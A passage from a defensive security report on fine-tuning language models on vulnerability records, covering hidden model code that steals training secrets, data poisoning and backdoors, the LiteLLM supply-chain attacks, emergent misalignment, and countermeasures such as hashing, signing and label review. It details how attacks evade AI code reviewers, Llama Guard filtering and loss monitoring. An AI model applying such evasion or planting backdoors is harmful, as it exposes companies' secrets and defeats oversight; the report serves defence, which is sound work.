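At the same density, the invented company's 5 million tokens of records would contain 18,500 tokens of secrets. If a typical password or key takes 20 tokens, that is 925 secrets, and an attacker with a 98% success rate would get about 900 of them. A larger number of secrets is harder for a model to memorise. When secrets made up 0.68% of the tokens, the attack recovered 66.92% of them from the 3B model and 84.79% from the 8B model.

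The sample record contains no password, but the attacker decides what the hidden code searches for. CVE identifiers would be easy to find because they have a fixed format. Making the secrets longer reduced the success rate much less than adding more of them, so a model could perhaps memorise a one-sentence description of a flaw as well as a key. Li and colleagues did not test vulnerability records.

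The attacker needs a way to query the finished model. If only the invented company's security team uses it, the attacker would have to steal an employee's login or the weights. If the company builds the model into a product, any customer can query it. Each secret takes at least one query, and anyone reading the logs would easily notice several hundred strange queries of the same form from one account.

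### Looking for the theft

Four programs that scan code for dangerous patterns did not flag the altered code. Li and colleagues also asked AI models to review it, 20 times with Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 10 times with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. None of the reviews identified the theft, and both models interpreted the code as unusual engineering or data maintenance. The true detection rate could still be as high as about 10% after 30 failures, if the reviews were independent. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a reviewer who traced by hand how the training data moves through the code might find the theft.

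The training program normally displays the loss so that engineers can see whether training is going well. The hidden code leaves its own examples out of the displayed loss, which looks much like that of an ordinary run. Training takes 13.8% longer, so a ten-hour run would take about 11 hours and 20 minutes. A company that has never trained the same model with clean code would have no normal training time to compare this with.

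Filtering the answers helps little. Llama Guard, a model from Meta that screens text for harmful content, let 23% of the stolen secrets through, and 94% when the hidden code scrambled them first. A filter that recognises the company's own passwords would catch more of the unscrambled ones.

With differential privacy at ε = 4, the attacker recovered nothing, but the model lost more than half of what it had gained from fine-tuning. An attacker who anticipates this defence can also switch it off with code that runs inside the training program.

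Removing credentials from the records before training is still worthwhile, though some usually remain. Canadian privacy regulators found sensitive information in conversations used to fine-tune GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, even after filtering and human review.

### A contributor who extracts other people's records

An attacker may be able to extract training data by contributing to the dataset, without supplying any code. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) studied models that a provider fine-tunes on questions and answers from many users. Their attacker is one of these users and knows roughly what the model is for, but not which base model the provider uses. The base model is harmless, and the attacker later receives only the fine-tuned model's written answers.

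The attacker submits ordinary questions and answers, and pairs some of them with a second exchange in which someone asks for a question on a topic, such as matrices, and the answer is the attacker's own question. From a few dozen examples, the model learns to answer such requests with questions like those in its training data. The attacker then asks for questions on hundreds of topics, and some of the answers are almost word for word what other users wrote.

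Furukawa and Oprea tested this with 5,040 ordinary training records about mathematics or programming. Adding 50 poisoned examples raised the share of other users' questions that the attacker recovered nearly word for word:

| Model and data | Without poisoning | With 50 poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, mathematics | 2.38% | 8.84% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics and programming | 1.90% | 5.85% |

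To decide what counts as nearly word for word, they used a similarity based on the number of single-character changes that turn one text into the other,

similarity = 1 − (changes / length of the longer text).

For the mathematics data, the similarity had to exceed 0.80, so a copy of a 200-character question could differ from the original in almost 40 characters. That many errors might change the numbers in a problem, but a description of a flaw with as many errors could still be useful to an attacker.

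Suppose the invented company and four others each contribute 1,000 vulnerability records to train a shared model, and one of the five wants to see the others' records. At the rates for Qwen2.5-14B, that company would recover about 95 of the others' 4,000 records without poisoning and about 354 with it. The real numbers might be quite different, because those rates were measured on mathematics questions rather than vulnerability records.

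Filters that look for unusual training data were poor at finding the poisoned examples. The best one reached an F-score of 0.378. With equal precision and recall, it would find about 38 of 100 poisoned examples and wrongly flag about 62 harmless ones.

The attack requires some control over the form of the training examples. In the invented company's labelled corpus, every answer is a label such as "vulnerable, CWE-639". If a program writes the examples from fixed fields, a contributor can't submit one in which a whole record is the answer. Computing the loss only on the labels may also help. In their main experiments, Furukawa and Oprea computed it on both the questions and the answers.

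Counting and limiting each account's requests would also help. The experiments allowed 100 answers for each of roughly 400 topics, or about 40,000 in total. At 200 answers a day, one account would need about 200 days to collect them.

### The LiteLLM releases of March and October 2026

Model code is only a small part of the software on a training machine, and attackers have already tampered with other parts. In 2026, attackers twice got malware into official releases of LiteLLM, an open-source program that developers use to send requests to many different AI models. The security firm Socket puts LiteLLM's downloads at about 23 million a week, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026).

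The attack in March started with Trivy, a vulnerability scanner that LiteLLM's build system ran. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* explains that LiteLLM's script always installed the newest version of Trivy. On 19 March a criminal group called TeamPCP published a tampered version, which stole LiteLLM's access token for PyPI, the public index from which Python programmers install packages. The group used the token to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM on 24 March. They stayed online for about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026).

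*153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Hudson Rock, a security firm, later obtained a 153 GB archive from the attack. The firm linked 118,829 collections of data from build machines to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Microsoft, Samsung and Cisco. Many other files contain passwords but nothing that identifies their owner, so some companies may not know that the thieves have their credentials. The archive does not show how many of the exposed companies suffered a break-in afterwards.

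LiteLLM then rebuilt its release process. Dholakia writes in *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* that tests and scans now run in isolated environments, while a separate repository handles releases. LiteLLM also began signing its container images (packages containing a program and everything it needs to run). It adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishing, under which a named build process proves its identity for each upload, leaving no lasting token to steal. According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, only an account tied to a particular office laptop could publish.

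Most of these protections were still in place when malware appeared in version 1.107.0 on 21 October. LiteLLM (2026) states that its own release pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version. Its first reports suspected that the tokens had come from log files, but it corrected this two days later in a root-cause analysis, which The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarises:

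- On 27 May, someone at LiteLLM accidentally published the master key to an experimental internal system. The team noticed and flagged the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it.
- On 10 October, 136 days later, the attacker used the key to enter that system and found an access token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. The token gave control over all of LiteLLM's repositories.
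- The attacker used this control to steal similar tokens from two engineers.
- In the week of the attack, LiteLLM had relaxed the laptop rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker started one with the first engineer's token and approved it with the second's.

The malicious package was on PyPI for 101 minutes and was downloaded about 49,000 times. LiteLLM normally gets about 23 million downloads a week, or about 230,000 in 101 minutes, so roughly four fifths of users probably got an older version, perhaps because their systems were set to install a specific one.

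The malware ran whenever Python started, even in programs that never used LiteLLM. It collected cloud logins, keys to code repositories, browser passwords and access files for AI coding assistants. About four and a half hours later, the attacker was testing stolen cloud credentials. On a machine that trains models, such credentials often give access to the stored training data and may also give access to the company's source code.

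### Which check would have stopped what

The table considers each check from the position of a company that downloads the model or the package.

| Check | Theft through model code | LiteLLM, March | LiteLLM, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a model's own code | Stops it | No effect | No effect |
| Weight files that can't run code | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Fixed versions and hashes | No effect if the first copy was malicious | Stops it | Stops it |
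| Isolated training machine | No effect | Keeps stolen credentials inside | Keeps stolen credentials inside |
| Signature | No effect | Stops it if the project signs its packages | No effect |
| Provenance | No effect | Stops it if the project publishes provenance | Stops it if the company checks the source |
| Bill of materials | Finds the affected models | Finds the affected machines | Finds the affected machines |

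None of these checks would stop Furukawa and Oprea's contributor, whose examples enter the dataset through the normal route.

Refusing to run code shipped with a model is the only complete protection against the attack by Li and colleagues, who recommend it as the most direct defence. The invented company can choose a base model whose design the library already supports. If it needs a newer design, it can keep its own copy of the publisher's code and have someone review it, though the AI reviews show that a reviewer may easily miss the hidden part. Either way, the weights alone could still contain a trap, so the company should prefer a publisher it has reason to trust.

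Weight files can carry code too. PyTorch, the most common library for training models, traditionally saved weights in Python's pickle format, which can contain instructions that the computer runs when it opens the file. Hugging Face developed the safetensors format to prevent this. A safetensors file consists of a list of the matrices' names, shapes and positions, followed by their values, so opening it can't start a program. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch has also restricted by default what pickle files can do.

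The safetensors format would not have stopped the theft of secrets, because Li and colleagues put their instructions in a separate code file. A company that checks only the weight files might therefore wrongly conclude that the model is safe.

### Fixed versions and hashes

Pinning means naming the exact version of every package that a system installs. LiteLLM's official container image was unaffected by the March attack because its packages were pinned. If LiteLLM had also pinned the Trivy scanner, its build system would not have installed the tampered version.

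Whoever controls a project can sometimes attach an existing version number or tag to a different file. In October, the container tags "latest" and "main-stable" pointed to the malicious image for more than two and a half hours. A company can prevent this kind of substitution by recording a file's hash when it first approves a package and having its systems refuse any file that doesn't match. The usual hash function, SHA-256, gives every file a 256-bit fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same fingerprint.

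Without pinning, exposure depends on when systems happen to rebuild. If the invented company's machines rebuilt their software 20 times on 21 October, at random moments, each rebuild had a chance of 101 / 1,440, or 7%, of falling within the 101 minutes. The chance that at least one did so is

1 − (1 − 0.07)²⁰ ≈ 77%.

Pinning also delays updates, including security fixes, so a company has to update its pinned versions regularly. A one-week wait before installing new releases would have avoided both LiteLLM attacks, since PyPI withdrew the packages within two hours. But attackers exploited the BeyondTrust flaw within four days of its disclosure, so the company should let urgent fixes through sooner, after a person reviews them.

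A hash would not help against a model that was malicious from the start, because the company would record the hash of the tampered code, and the check at each use would only confirm that the code had not changed.

### Isolated training machines

Malware from the LiteLLM packages could still have run on a training machine without an internet connection, but it could not have sent anything to the attacker. If the machine holds only the credentials it needs to read the dataset, there are also few for malware to steal. LiteLLM's build system lacked this protection in March, when a scanner that only needed to read code ran in an environment that also held the token for publishing releases.

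Li and colleagues assumed a training machine with no network connection, and their attack still succeeded, so the company must treat the finished adapter as if it contained every secret in the training data. It should let only people who are allowed to read that data query the model or see its answers.

Isolation also slows work. Engineers can't install a missing package during a training run, so the company needs an internal copy of the packages it has approved. That copy is the natural place to check their hashes.

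### Signatures and provenance

A hash shows that a file is the same as one the company has seen before. For a new release, the company also needs to know who made it, which a digital signature can show. The publisher keeps a private key secret and gives out a matching public key. The publisher's software hashes the file and uses the private key to sign the hash. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature matches the file and was made with the private key.

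Large models consist of many files, and an attacker might replace only one of them. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of its model-signing tool in April 2025. The tool hashes every file and signs the list of hashes, so that checking the signature and hashes reveals any missing or altered file. The chip maker NVIDIA began signing the models in its public catalogue the same year.

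Someone who steals a private key can sign whatever they like. LiteLLM replaced the key for its container images on 23 October and stopped using a stored key in November. It now uses keyless signing, in which the build process proves its identity and receives a certificate that expires within minutes. This protects against a stolen key, but it would not have stopped the October attack, because the attacker ran LiteLLM's genuine build process, which would have received a genuine certificate.

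A provenance record also describes how the file was produced. SLSA defines increasing levels of assurance for these records. In version 1.0 (2023), the first level requires a record of the build, and higher levels require a hosted build service to sign the record and isolate each build from the others. Version 1.2 (2025) added levels for source code, the highest of which requires a second person to review changes.

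After the March attack, LiteLLM announced that it would add SLSA provenance so that users could verify where a release came from. Socket found that the build record of the malicious container image in the October attack listed Berri-AI/litellm as its source, while the genuine project is BerriAI/litellm. A person could easily overlook the extra hyphen, but a program that compared the name with the expected one would have rejected the image before anyone ran it.

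The attacker could probably have avoided this mistake by using the owner's token to put the malware in the genuine repository, which would have given the build record the right name. A rule that two people must approve each change may not help either, because the attacker had the tokens of two engineers. At LiteLLM, one person used both of the accounts that the approval rule required.

Users could also have compared the package with the official source of version 1.107.0 on GitHub, which did not contain the malware. After the March attack, LiteLLM compared older releases with the matching source code in the same way and published the releases' hashes.

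### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials lists the components of a program and their versions. An AI bill of materials also lists the base model, the datasets and the adapters. The CycloneDX format has covered models and datasets since version 1.5 (2023), and SPDX, the other widely used format, has covered them since version 3.0 (2024).

The list speeds up the response to an attack but doesn't prevent one. LiteLLM warned in March that projects might have installed the malicious package as a dependency of another package. With a complete list for every machine, the invented company could search for version 1.107.0 and find the affected machines within minutes. It would then replace every password those machines could reach, because installing a clean version isn't enough after the malware has run.

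For AI models, the list is most useful when it links each adapter to its base model. If researchers discovered hidden instructions in a popular model's code, the company would need to find every adapter it had trained with that code, including forgotten experiments.

The bill of materials is sensitive if it describes the training data in detail. An entry such as "40 records of missing ownership checks, invoice service" would reveal the pattern the company wants to protect. A dataset name and a hash are enough to identify the data.

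### One adapter from dataset to deployment

Suppose the invented company wants to fine-tune a LoRA adapter on the 4,900 records of flaws it has already fixed. It could connect the checks in the following way:

1. A program adds a long random value to each record and calculates the hash. It then calculates one hash from the whole list of hashes, h = H(h₁, h₂, …, h₄₉₀₀). The head of security reviews the records that changed since the last version and signs h. The list takes up 4,900 × 32 = 156,800 bytes, so the company can keep every old version.
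2. An engineer downloads a base model in the safetensors format, chooses a design that the library supports without extra code, and records the hashes of the files.
3. The company builds the training software from pinned packages and records the hash of the result.
4. The isolated training machine calculates all three hashes again. It stops if one of them differs from the approved value.
5. When training ends, the training system writes the provenance record and signs it with a key that the engineers can't read.
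6. A colleague who didn't train the model tests the adapter and signs it for release.
7. The server that runs the model calculates the hashes of the adapter and the base model, checks both signatures, and compares the provenance record with the list of approved datasets, models and software. It loads the adapter only if everything matches.

The provenance record could look like this, with invented and shortened hashes:

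| Entry | Value |
|---|---|
| Dataset | Fixed flaws, 4,900 records, hash 7c1e… |
| Base model | 7 billion weights, hash 93ab… |
| Training software | Hash e05d… |
| Training script | Version 4f2a… in the company's own repository |
| Adapter | 17 MB, hash b86f… |
| Produced by | Training system, job 212 |

Each step catches a different mistake or attack. If someone swaps the labels on a pair of records after step 1, the hash of the dataset changes and step 4 fails. The list of individual hashes also shows which records are different, so the company doesn't have to reread all 4,900. If an intruder replaces the adapter on the server, its hash no longer matches the provenance record. If an engineer trains an adapter on a laptop, the adapter has no signature from the training system, so the server refuses to load it.

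The server has to check the base model as well as the adapter, because its answers depend on both. It should repeat the check each time it loads the files, because a check done only at release would miss a file that someone replaces later.

The company can start with the checks that take the least work. Pinning the model version, using safetensors and refusing to run extra code require a few settings, whereas a separate signing system needs someone to maintain it. For a company with one adapter and a small security team, comparing a hash by hand before each release would catch a replaced file without a signing system.

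### A valid signature on a harmful model

A signature shows who released a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the file is harmless. The signature on LiteLLM's malicious container image was valid, because LiteLLM's own process had made it.

In the seven steps above, a mistake in one step can go undetected in the later ones. Labels that someone swapped before step 1 would get a valid signature if the reviewer overlooked them. The 50 poisoned examples from a dishonest contributor would pass every later check. If the engineer had let a tampered base model run its own code in step 2, every entry in the provenance record would be accurate, but the signed adapter would contain the company's passwords.

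The tests in step 6 could find some of these problems, but they can't rule them out. Li and colleagues ran an automated search for the questions that make their model reveal secrets, and it found none in 500 steps. Another defence removes unusual words from a user's question, but the attack still succeeded 99.89% of the time against it. A tester who doesn't know the form of the questions is unlikely to do better. The company could also compare how much each layer of the model changed during training. Li and colleagues suggest this as a way to detect their attack, but nobody has shown that it works.

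A signature also remains valid after someone discovers that the signed release is malicious. A company that had saved the malicious LiteLLM image and still trusted the old public key could verify the image today. The invented company's server therefore needs to check a list of withdrawn releases before it loads a model. If the company learns that a base model was malicious, it can search its provenance records for that model's hash, add every adapter trained from the model to the list, and replace the passwords that were in the training data.

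## Poisoned labels and insecure code in training data

A company can digitally sign a dataset whose labels are already wrong. A few dozen altered records can make a code model write unsafe code for one kind of task without making it worse at other tasks. Even with correct records, training a model to write vulnerable code may make it behave badly in conversations unrelated to code. Training it to recognise vulnerable code is probably much safer.

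### Replacing safe code with vulnerable code

Cotroneo, Improta and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerabilities in AI Code Generators*, tampered with the training data of models that write Python code from English descriptions. They kept each description but replaced some of the safe code with vulnerable code that does the same job. For example, code that creates a 2,048-bit encryption key is changed to create a 1,024-bit one. Unlike a backdoor, this attack needs no trigger phrase, so any developer who asks for something similar to an altered example may get vulnerable code.

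In each experiment they altered 20 examples, or 2.9% of the training data, to contain the same kind of flaw. They then gave the model 33 or 34 new descriptions of tasks where that kind of flaw could occur, and checked by hand the code it wrote. The table shows the share of this code that was vulnerable.

| Kind of flaw | CodeBERT | CodeT5+ | Seq2Seq |
|---|---|---|---|
| User input that reaches a sensitive operation unchecked | 11.8% | 41.2% | 8.8% |
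| Insecure settings, such as no certificate check | 27.3% | 36.4% | 9.1% |
| Weak protection of data, such as short keys | 33.3% | 33.3% | 6.1% |

Without the altered examples, none of the models wrote vulnerable code in this test. With 40 altered examples (5.8% of the data), the highest rate of vulnerable answers was about 81%. The rates are rough, because a single answer changes them by three percentage points. Seq2Seq, which was trained only on this small dataset, was the hardest to poison. The other two had already been trained on large amounts of code, and Cotroneo and colleagues think this makes them better at writing code and easier to poison.

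The tampering did not make the code visibly worse. Similarity to a reference solution rose from 46.0% to 46.6% for CodeBERT and fell from 48.2% to 47.6% for CodeT5+, but neither change was statistically significant. Similarity is a weak test of security, since a program with a 1,024-bit key differs from the safe one in only three characters. The models are also small and old, and their code often differed greatly from the reference.

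### Why average accuracy hides a missed flaw

Tampering can also affect models that look for flaws. *Poison Attack and Defense on Deep Source Code Processing Models* (2022) presents CodePoisoner, which plants backdoors in several kinds of code model, including models that detect defects. Its methods include renaming identifiers and inserting code that never runs. An insider at the invented company could use a simpler method, swapping labels without changing the code.

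Suppose the company's 5,000 records give 5,000 pairs, or 10,000 labelled functions. Forty pairs concern missing ownership checks, and the insider swaps the labels on 30 of them. This mislabels only 0.6% of all the functions, but three quarters of the examples of this flaw. Microsoft's researchers found that random label errors do little harm, but those errors were spread over all kinds of reports.

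The company then tests the detector on 1,000 correctly labelled functions, of which about eight come from the ownership pairs. If the detector used to be right 90% of the time, it got about seven of the eight right. If it now gets all eight wrong, its accuracy falls from 90.0% to 89.3%. The standard error of a test this size is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0095,

or 0.95 percentage points, so the drop is smaller than ordinary random variation.

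The drop in measured accuracy nearly disappears if the company picks its test functions at random from the tampered corpus. About six of the eight then have swapped labels, which match the wrong answers the detector has learned. Its measured accuracy is 89.9%, although it fails to flag any missing ownership check.

### How many poisoned documents it takes

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents in the training data matters far more than their share. Earlier research assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed share, such as 0.1%, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large model.

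The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and gave the larger models more text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, continued with a trigger phrase and ended in random tokens. The attack succeeds if the model writes gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a success.

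The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

The researchers also poisoned fine-tuning data, which is closer to the invented company's situation. In one test, they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on English questions and answers, mixed with poisoned examples in which the question ended with a trigger phrase and the answer was in German. The model switched to German more than 80% of the time once 50 to 90 examples were poisoned, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

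In another test, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests only when the trigger was present. They picked one model with 100 poisoned examples among 1,000 and compared it with a model fine-tuned without any:

| Test (100 questions each) | Original model | Fine-tuned, clean | Fine-tuned, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier science questions | 95% | 50% | 75% |
| Harder science questions | 84% | 41% | 54% |
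| Everyday physical reasoning | 76% | 58% | 69% |

Someone who chose between the two fine-tuned models by these scores would have picked the poisoned one. The researchers suggest that its more varied training data may explain its better scores.

### Whether this applies to a corpus of 5,000 records

The invented company's 5,000 records fall within the range that Souly and colleagues tested. From the GPT-3.5 Turbo results, they derived the formula

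success rate = (2 / n)^(0.9^k),

where n is the number of training examples and k is the number of poisoned ones. For a success rate of 80%, it gives k = 32 at 1,000 examples, 34 at 5,000 and 37 at 100,000. These numbers are below the 50 to 90 in the experiment, possibly because the published constants are rounded. The formula is therefore a better guide to the effect of n, which is very small: a corpus 100 times as large requires only about five more poisoned examples. Fifty to 90 examples would be 1.0% to 1.8% of the company's records.

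Training settings matter more. With 1,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90 when the researchers cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, to a sixteenth of its original value. They went through the data only once. A company that makes several passes shows the model each poisoned record several times, so fewer records might be enough.

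The result is less useful for predicting the effect of swapped labels. No clean example contains the trigger phrase, so nothing in the clean data contradicts the poisoned examples. But swapped labels on missing ownership checks compete with the correct labels on the same flaw, so the number an attacker needs probably depends on how many correct records cover that flaw, rather than on the size of the corpus. Thirty swapped pairs would probably be enough if there were 40 such records, but would change little if there were 1,000.

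Souly and colleagues did not test vulnerability detectors, and they leave open whether backdoors from the original training survive the further training that a public model normally receives. In one test, a backdoor planted at the start of fine-tuning had almost disappeared after 100,000 clean examples, 20 times the size of the company's corpus. Examples aimed at the unwanted behaviour worked much faster. When the researchers trained two poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo models further on German questions with English answers, 100 such examples reduced the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. Choosing these examples required knowing what the backdoor did, but the examples did not have to contain the trigger.

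### Insecure code as the answer

A model can also misbehave after training on data nobody has tampered with. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several models on examples in which the assistant answered with insecure code. The models then wrote insecure code, as expected, but also gave toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers intended. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on this work, the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming, so a company can't assume its own base model would react the same way.

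In the control conditions, the effect did not appear after fine-tuning on secure code or on insecure code framed as educational, so neither training on code nor the flaws themselves are enough to produce it. An assistant that writes insecure code for teaching helps the user, but one that gives it in reply to an ordinary request harms them. A plausible explanation is that the training examples rewarded the model for acting like an assistant that harms people, and the model then acted that way on other subjects. The controls fit this explanation but do not prove it.

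Another possibility is that narrow fine-tuning wears away a model's earlier safety training, as the subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* suggests. There is good evidence that this happens. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reports that 100 or fewer harmful examples largely removed the safety training of Llama-2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and that fine-tuning for harmless purposes also weakened safety. But this alone doesn't account for the educational control, which also used insecure code. The 2023 study tested whether a model obeys harmful requests, whereas Betley and colleagues asked general questions and got harmful answers. Harmless training data could therefore make a model more obedient without making it hostile.

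A company may have a good reason to train a model to write vulnerable code, such as producing test cases for its scanner. The educational control suggests stating that purpose in every training request as a precaution. The company should also keep this model separate from its general assistant and test it with questions on other subjects before anyone uses it.

### Vulnerable code as the input

A detector doesn't need to write vulnerable code at all. The same invoice function can appear in training data in different roles:

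| Training request | Answer | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| Write a function that fetches an invoice | The function without the ownership check | To write the flaw |
| Write a function that fetches an invoice | The function with the check | To write the fix |
| Is this function safe? (followed by the function without the check) | "Vulnerable, CWE-639" | To recognise the flaw |

The experiment by Betley and colleagues corresponds to the first row. In the last row, the answer is correct and useful to the person who asked, so training on it should not teach the model to act against users. This is an inference from how training works, since the control conditions did not include a classifier.

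The distinction depends on which tokens the training program uses to compute the loss, a setting that engineers can easily overlook. Some programs use the whole text, including the request. If the invoice function has 300 tokens and the label has 10, 97% of the tokens in the loss are code, and most of the training teaches the model to reproduce the vulnerable function. Computing the loss only on the label avoids this.

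### Security knowledge and weaker safeguards

Training on security material in general can make a model easier to attack. In *CyberLLMInstruct*, ElZemity, Arief and Li (2025) built a dataset of 54,928 cyber security questions and answers and fine-tuned seven open models on it. They deliberately included malicious material, such as malware code and phishing texts, alongside harmless explanations. They ran 275 attacks on each model before and after the training and scored its resistance from 0 (completely vulnerable) to 1 (fully secure). They also tested security knowledge with CyberMetric, a set of 10,000 multiple-choice questions.

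| Model | Resistance to prompt injection, before | After | CyberMetric accuracy, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.95 | 0.15 | 71.3% | 88.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 74.8% | 88.9% |
| Phi 3 Mini 3.8B | 0.88 | 0.40 | 4.8% | 19.2% |

All seven models became less secure against every category of attack, and all of them answered more questions correctly. Fine-tuning may have taught some of the models the expected answer format as well as the subject, which would account for part of the improvement in correct answers. CyberMetric questions have four possible answers, so guessing gives 25%, and a model that scores 4.8% is probably answering in a form that the scoring program can't read.

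The loss of resistance is large, but its cause is unclear. ElZemity and colleagues did not train a model on the harmless records alone, so they can't tell how much of the damage came from the malicious ones. They also trained for ten epochs, which is a lot, and used other language models to write the attacks and judge the answers. The invented company's records contain no malware, so the effect on its models might be smaller, though the 2023 results suggest it would not be zero.

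Prompt injection is a particular danger for an assistant that reads bug reports from outsiders, as the Cyrex team's attack on HackerOne's Hai showed. A company that fine-tunes such an assistant should run the same attacks before and after training. A detector that can only output a label is less exposed, because an injected command could at most change the label.

### Training on repaired code

Vulnerability records can also make a model's code safer. He, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*, developed SafeCoder, a method that trains a model on pairs of vulnerable and repaired programs. It works as follows:

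1. A program compares the two versions and marks the tokens that differ. In one pair these are the key lengths, 2048 in the repaired program and 1024 in the vulnerable one.
2. For a marked token in the repaired program, the loss is the usual −ln P, where P is the token's probability, so training makes the token more likely.
3. For a marked token in the vulnerable program, the loss is −ln(1 − P), which is 0.92 at P = 0.6 and 0.11 at P = 0.1. Training makes the token less likely.
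4. The training program mixes these pairs with ordinary instructions and answers, so that the model keeps its other abilities.

He and colleagues trained six models this way, using 1,268 pairs that covered 25 types of flaw. They then had each model write code for 60 tasks in which a flaw could easily occur. The table shows the share of secure programs for three of the models.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary instructions only | With SafeCoder |
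|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-1B | 55.6% | 62.9% | 92.1% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 57.0% | 66.6% | 91.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 55.5% | 63.1% | 89.6% |

On a standard programming test, the SafeCoder versions of these three models scored 0.9 to 1.5 percentage points lower than the versions trained only on ordinary instructions. Li, Rabbi and colleagues had improved security far less by training on repaired code alone. The marking seems to explain part of the difference, because security fell to about 80% in two models when He and colleagues computed the loss on all tokens. Leaving out the penalty for vulnerable code reduced security to 87.0% in one model and 79.0% in the other.

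The method may work less well on the sample record. The invoice fix only adds a check, so every token in the vulnerable version also appears in the repaired one. Step 1 would therefore mark nothing in the vulnerable version, and the model would learn only from the repaired one.

SafeCoder did not clearly help with types of flaw that were missing from the training data. On such tasks, Mistral-7B improved from 57.7% to 67.4%, but StarCoder-1B fell from 61.4% to 57.4%, and the other two models hardly changed. A company whose developers often forget ownership checks would therefore need examples of that mistake in its training data. This is a good reason to use its own vulnerability history and to check those examples carefully, since the model depends on them.

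The results probably make the models look somewhat better than they are, because CodeQL, a static analyser, both selected many of the training pairs and evaluated the finished models' code. A model could learn to avoid the flaws CodeQL recognises without writing equally safe code in other respects.

### Checking the labels

Training data can contain wrong labels even when nobody has poisoned it. Many datasets treat the code before a security fix as vulnerable and the code after it as safe, but developers often make unrelated changes in the same commit. He et al. therefore accepted a commit only if CodeQL found a flaw before it and none afterwards. They searched 145 million commits from public projects for keywords and small changes, which left 150,000. CodeQL could analyse 25,000 of these and confirmed 1,211 fixes. The researchers then removed excess examples of two common types, leaving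 465. Some of the rejected commits may have been real fixes, because CodeQL recognises only some flaws.

Automatic checks are much worse at finding deliberate changes. Improta (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, tested three of them on the kind of attack that Cotroneo and colleagues carried out. Semgrep, another static analyser, found 35 of the 60 poisoned examples in a set of 1,200 training examples and wrongly flagged 80 safe ones, so only 30% of its alerts were correct. Its accuracy was 91%, lower than the 95% it would have scored by flagging nothing.

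The other two checks look at how a trained model represents each example internally. Spectral signature analysis searches for examples that stand out from the rest, and activation clustering sorts all examples into two groups, one of which should contain the poisoned ones. Their best F-scores were 0.34 and 0.40, and only when 20% of the data was poisoned. One version of the clustering method wrongly flagged 61% of the examples in an unpoisoned dataset. *Poison Attack and Defense on Deep Source Code Processing Models* presents a defence, CodeDetector, that found up to 100% of poisoned examples. Vulnerable code without a trigger looks like any other code, and Improta points out that such methods rely on poisoned examples looking unusual.

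Like the analysers in the Würth Phoenix study, Semgrep would probably miss the invoice flaw. The vulnerability record offers a better check because it contains the steps to reproduce the flaw, which the company can turn into a small test that requests someone else's invoice. The function labelled "vulnerable" should return the invoice, and the one labelled "safe" should refuse the request. If the labels are swapped, both functions fail the test. Writing such tests takes work, and some old versions of the software may no longer run, so the company could start with its most serious flaws.

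A person has to review the remaining labels. If the reviewer picks 250 of the 5,000 records at random, the chance that at least one of the 30 swapped pairs is among them is

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%.

This is far better than the 4% chance of catching a similar change in Microsoft's million titles, but one wrong label among 250 may look like an accident. Sorting the records by type of flaw first is more effective. Someone who reads all forty records on missing ownership checks in a row would notice that the unprotected version is labelled safe in most of them. At five minutes per record, one person would need about ten weeks to review the whole corpus. Afterwards, only new and changed records need review, and the list of signed hashes identifies these.

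A company could also look for records that weaken a model's safety training. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) proposes giving every training example, even one that looks harmless, a risk score before fine-tuning. According to its impact statement, an attacker could use the same scores to choose the most damaging data. These scores concern a model's general safety, so they would not reveal a swapped label on the invoice function.

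### Testing for a chosen flaw

A single average can't show whether a detector misses one type of flaw, so the company needs separate results for each type it cares about. To test for missing ownership checks, it could write new functions that lack the check, write repaired versions of them, and count how often the detector classifies both versions correctly. Someone other than the corpus maintainers should write these tests, and the tests should stay out of the training data.

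The number of tests depends on how weak an effect the company wants to notice. In the experiment by Cotroneo and colleagues, the least successful attack on a pre-trained model produced vulnerable code for 11.8% of the descriptions. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure at that rate, the company needs

ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.118) ≈ 24

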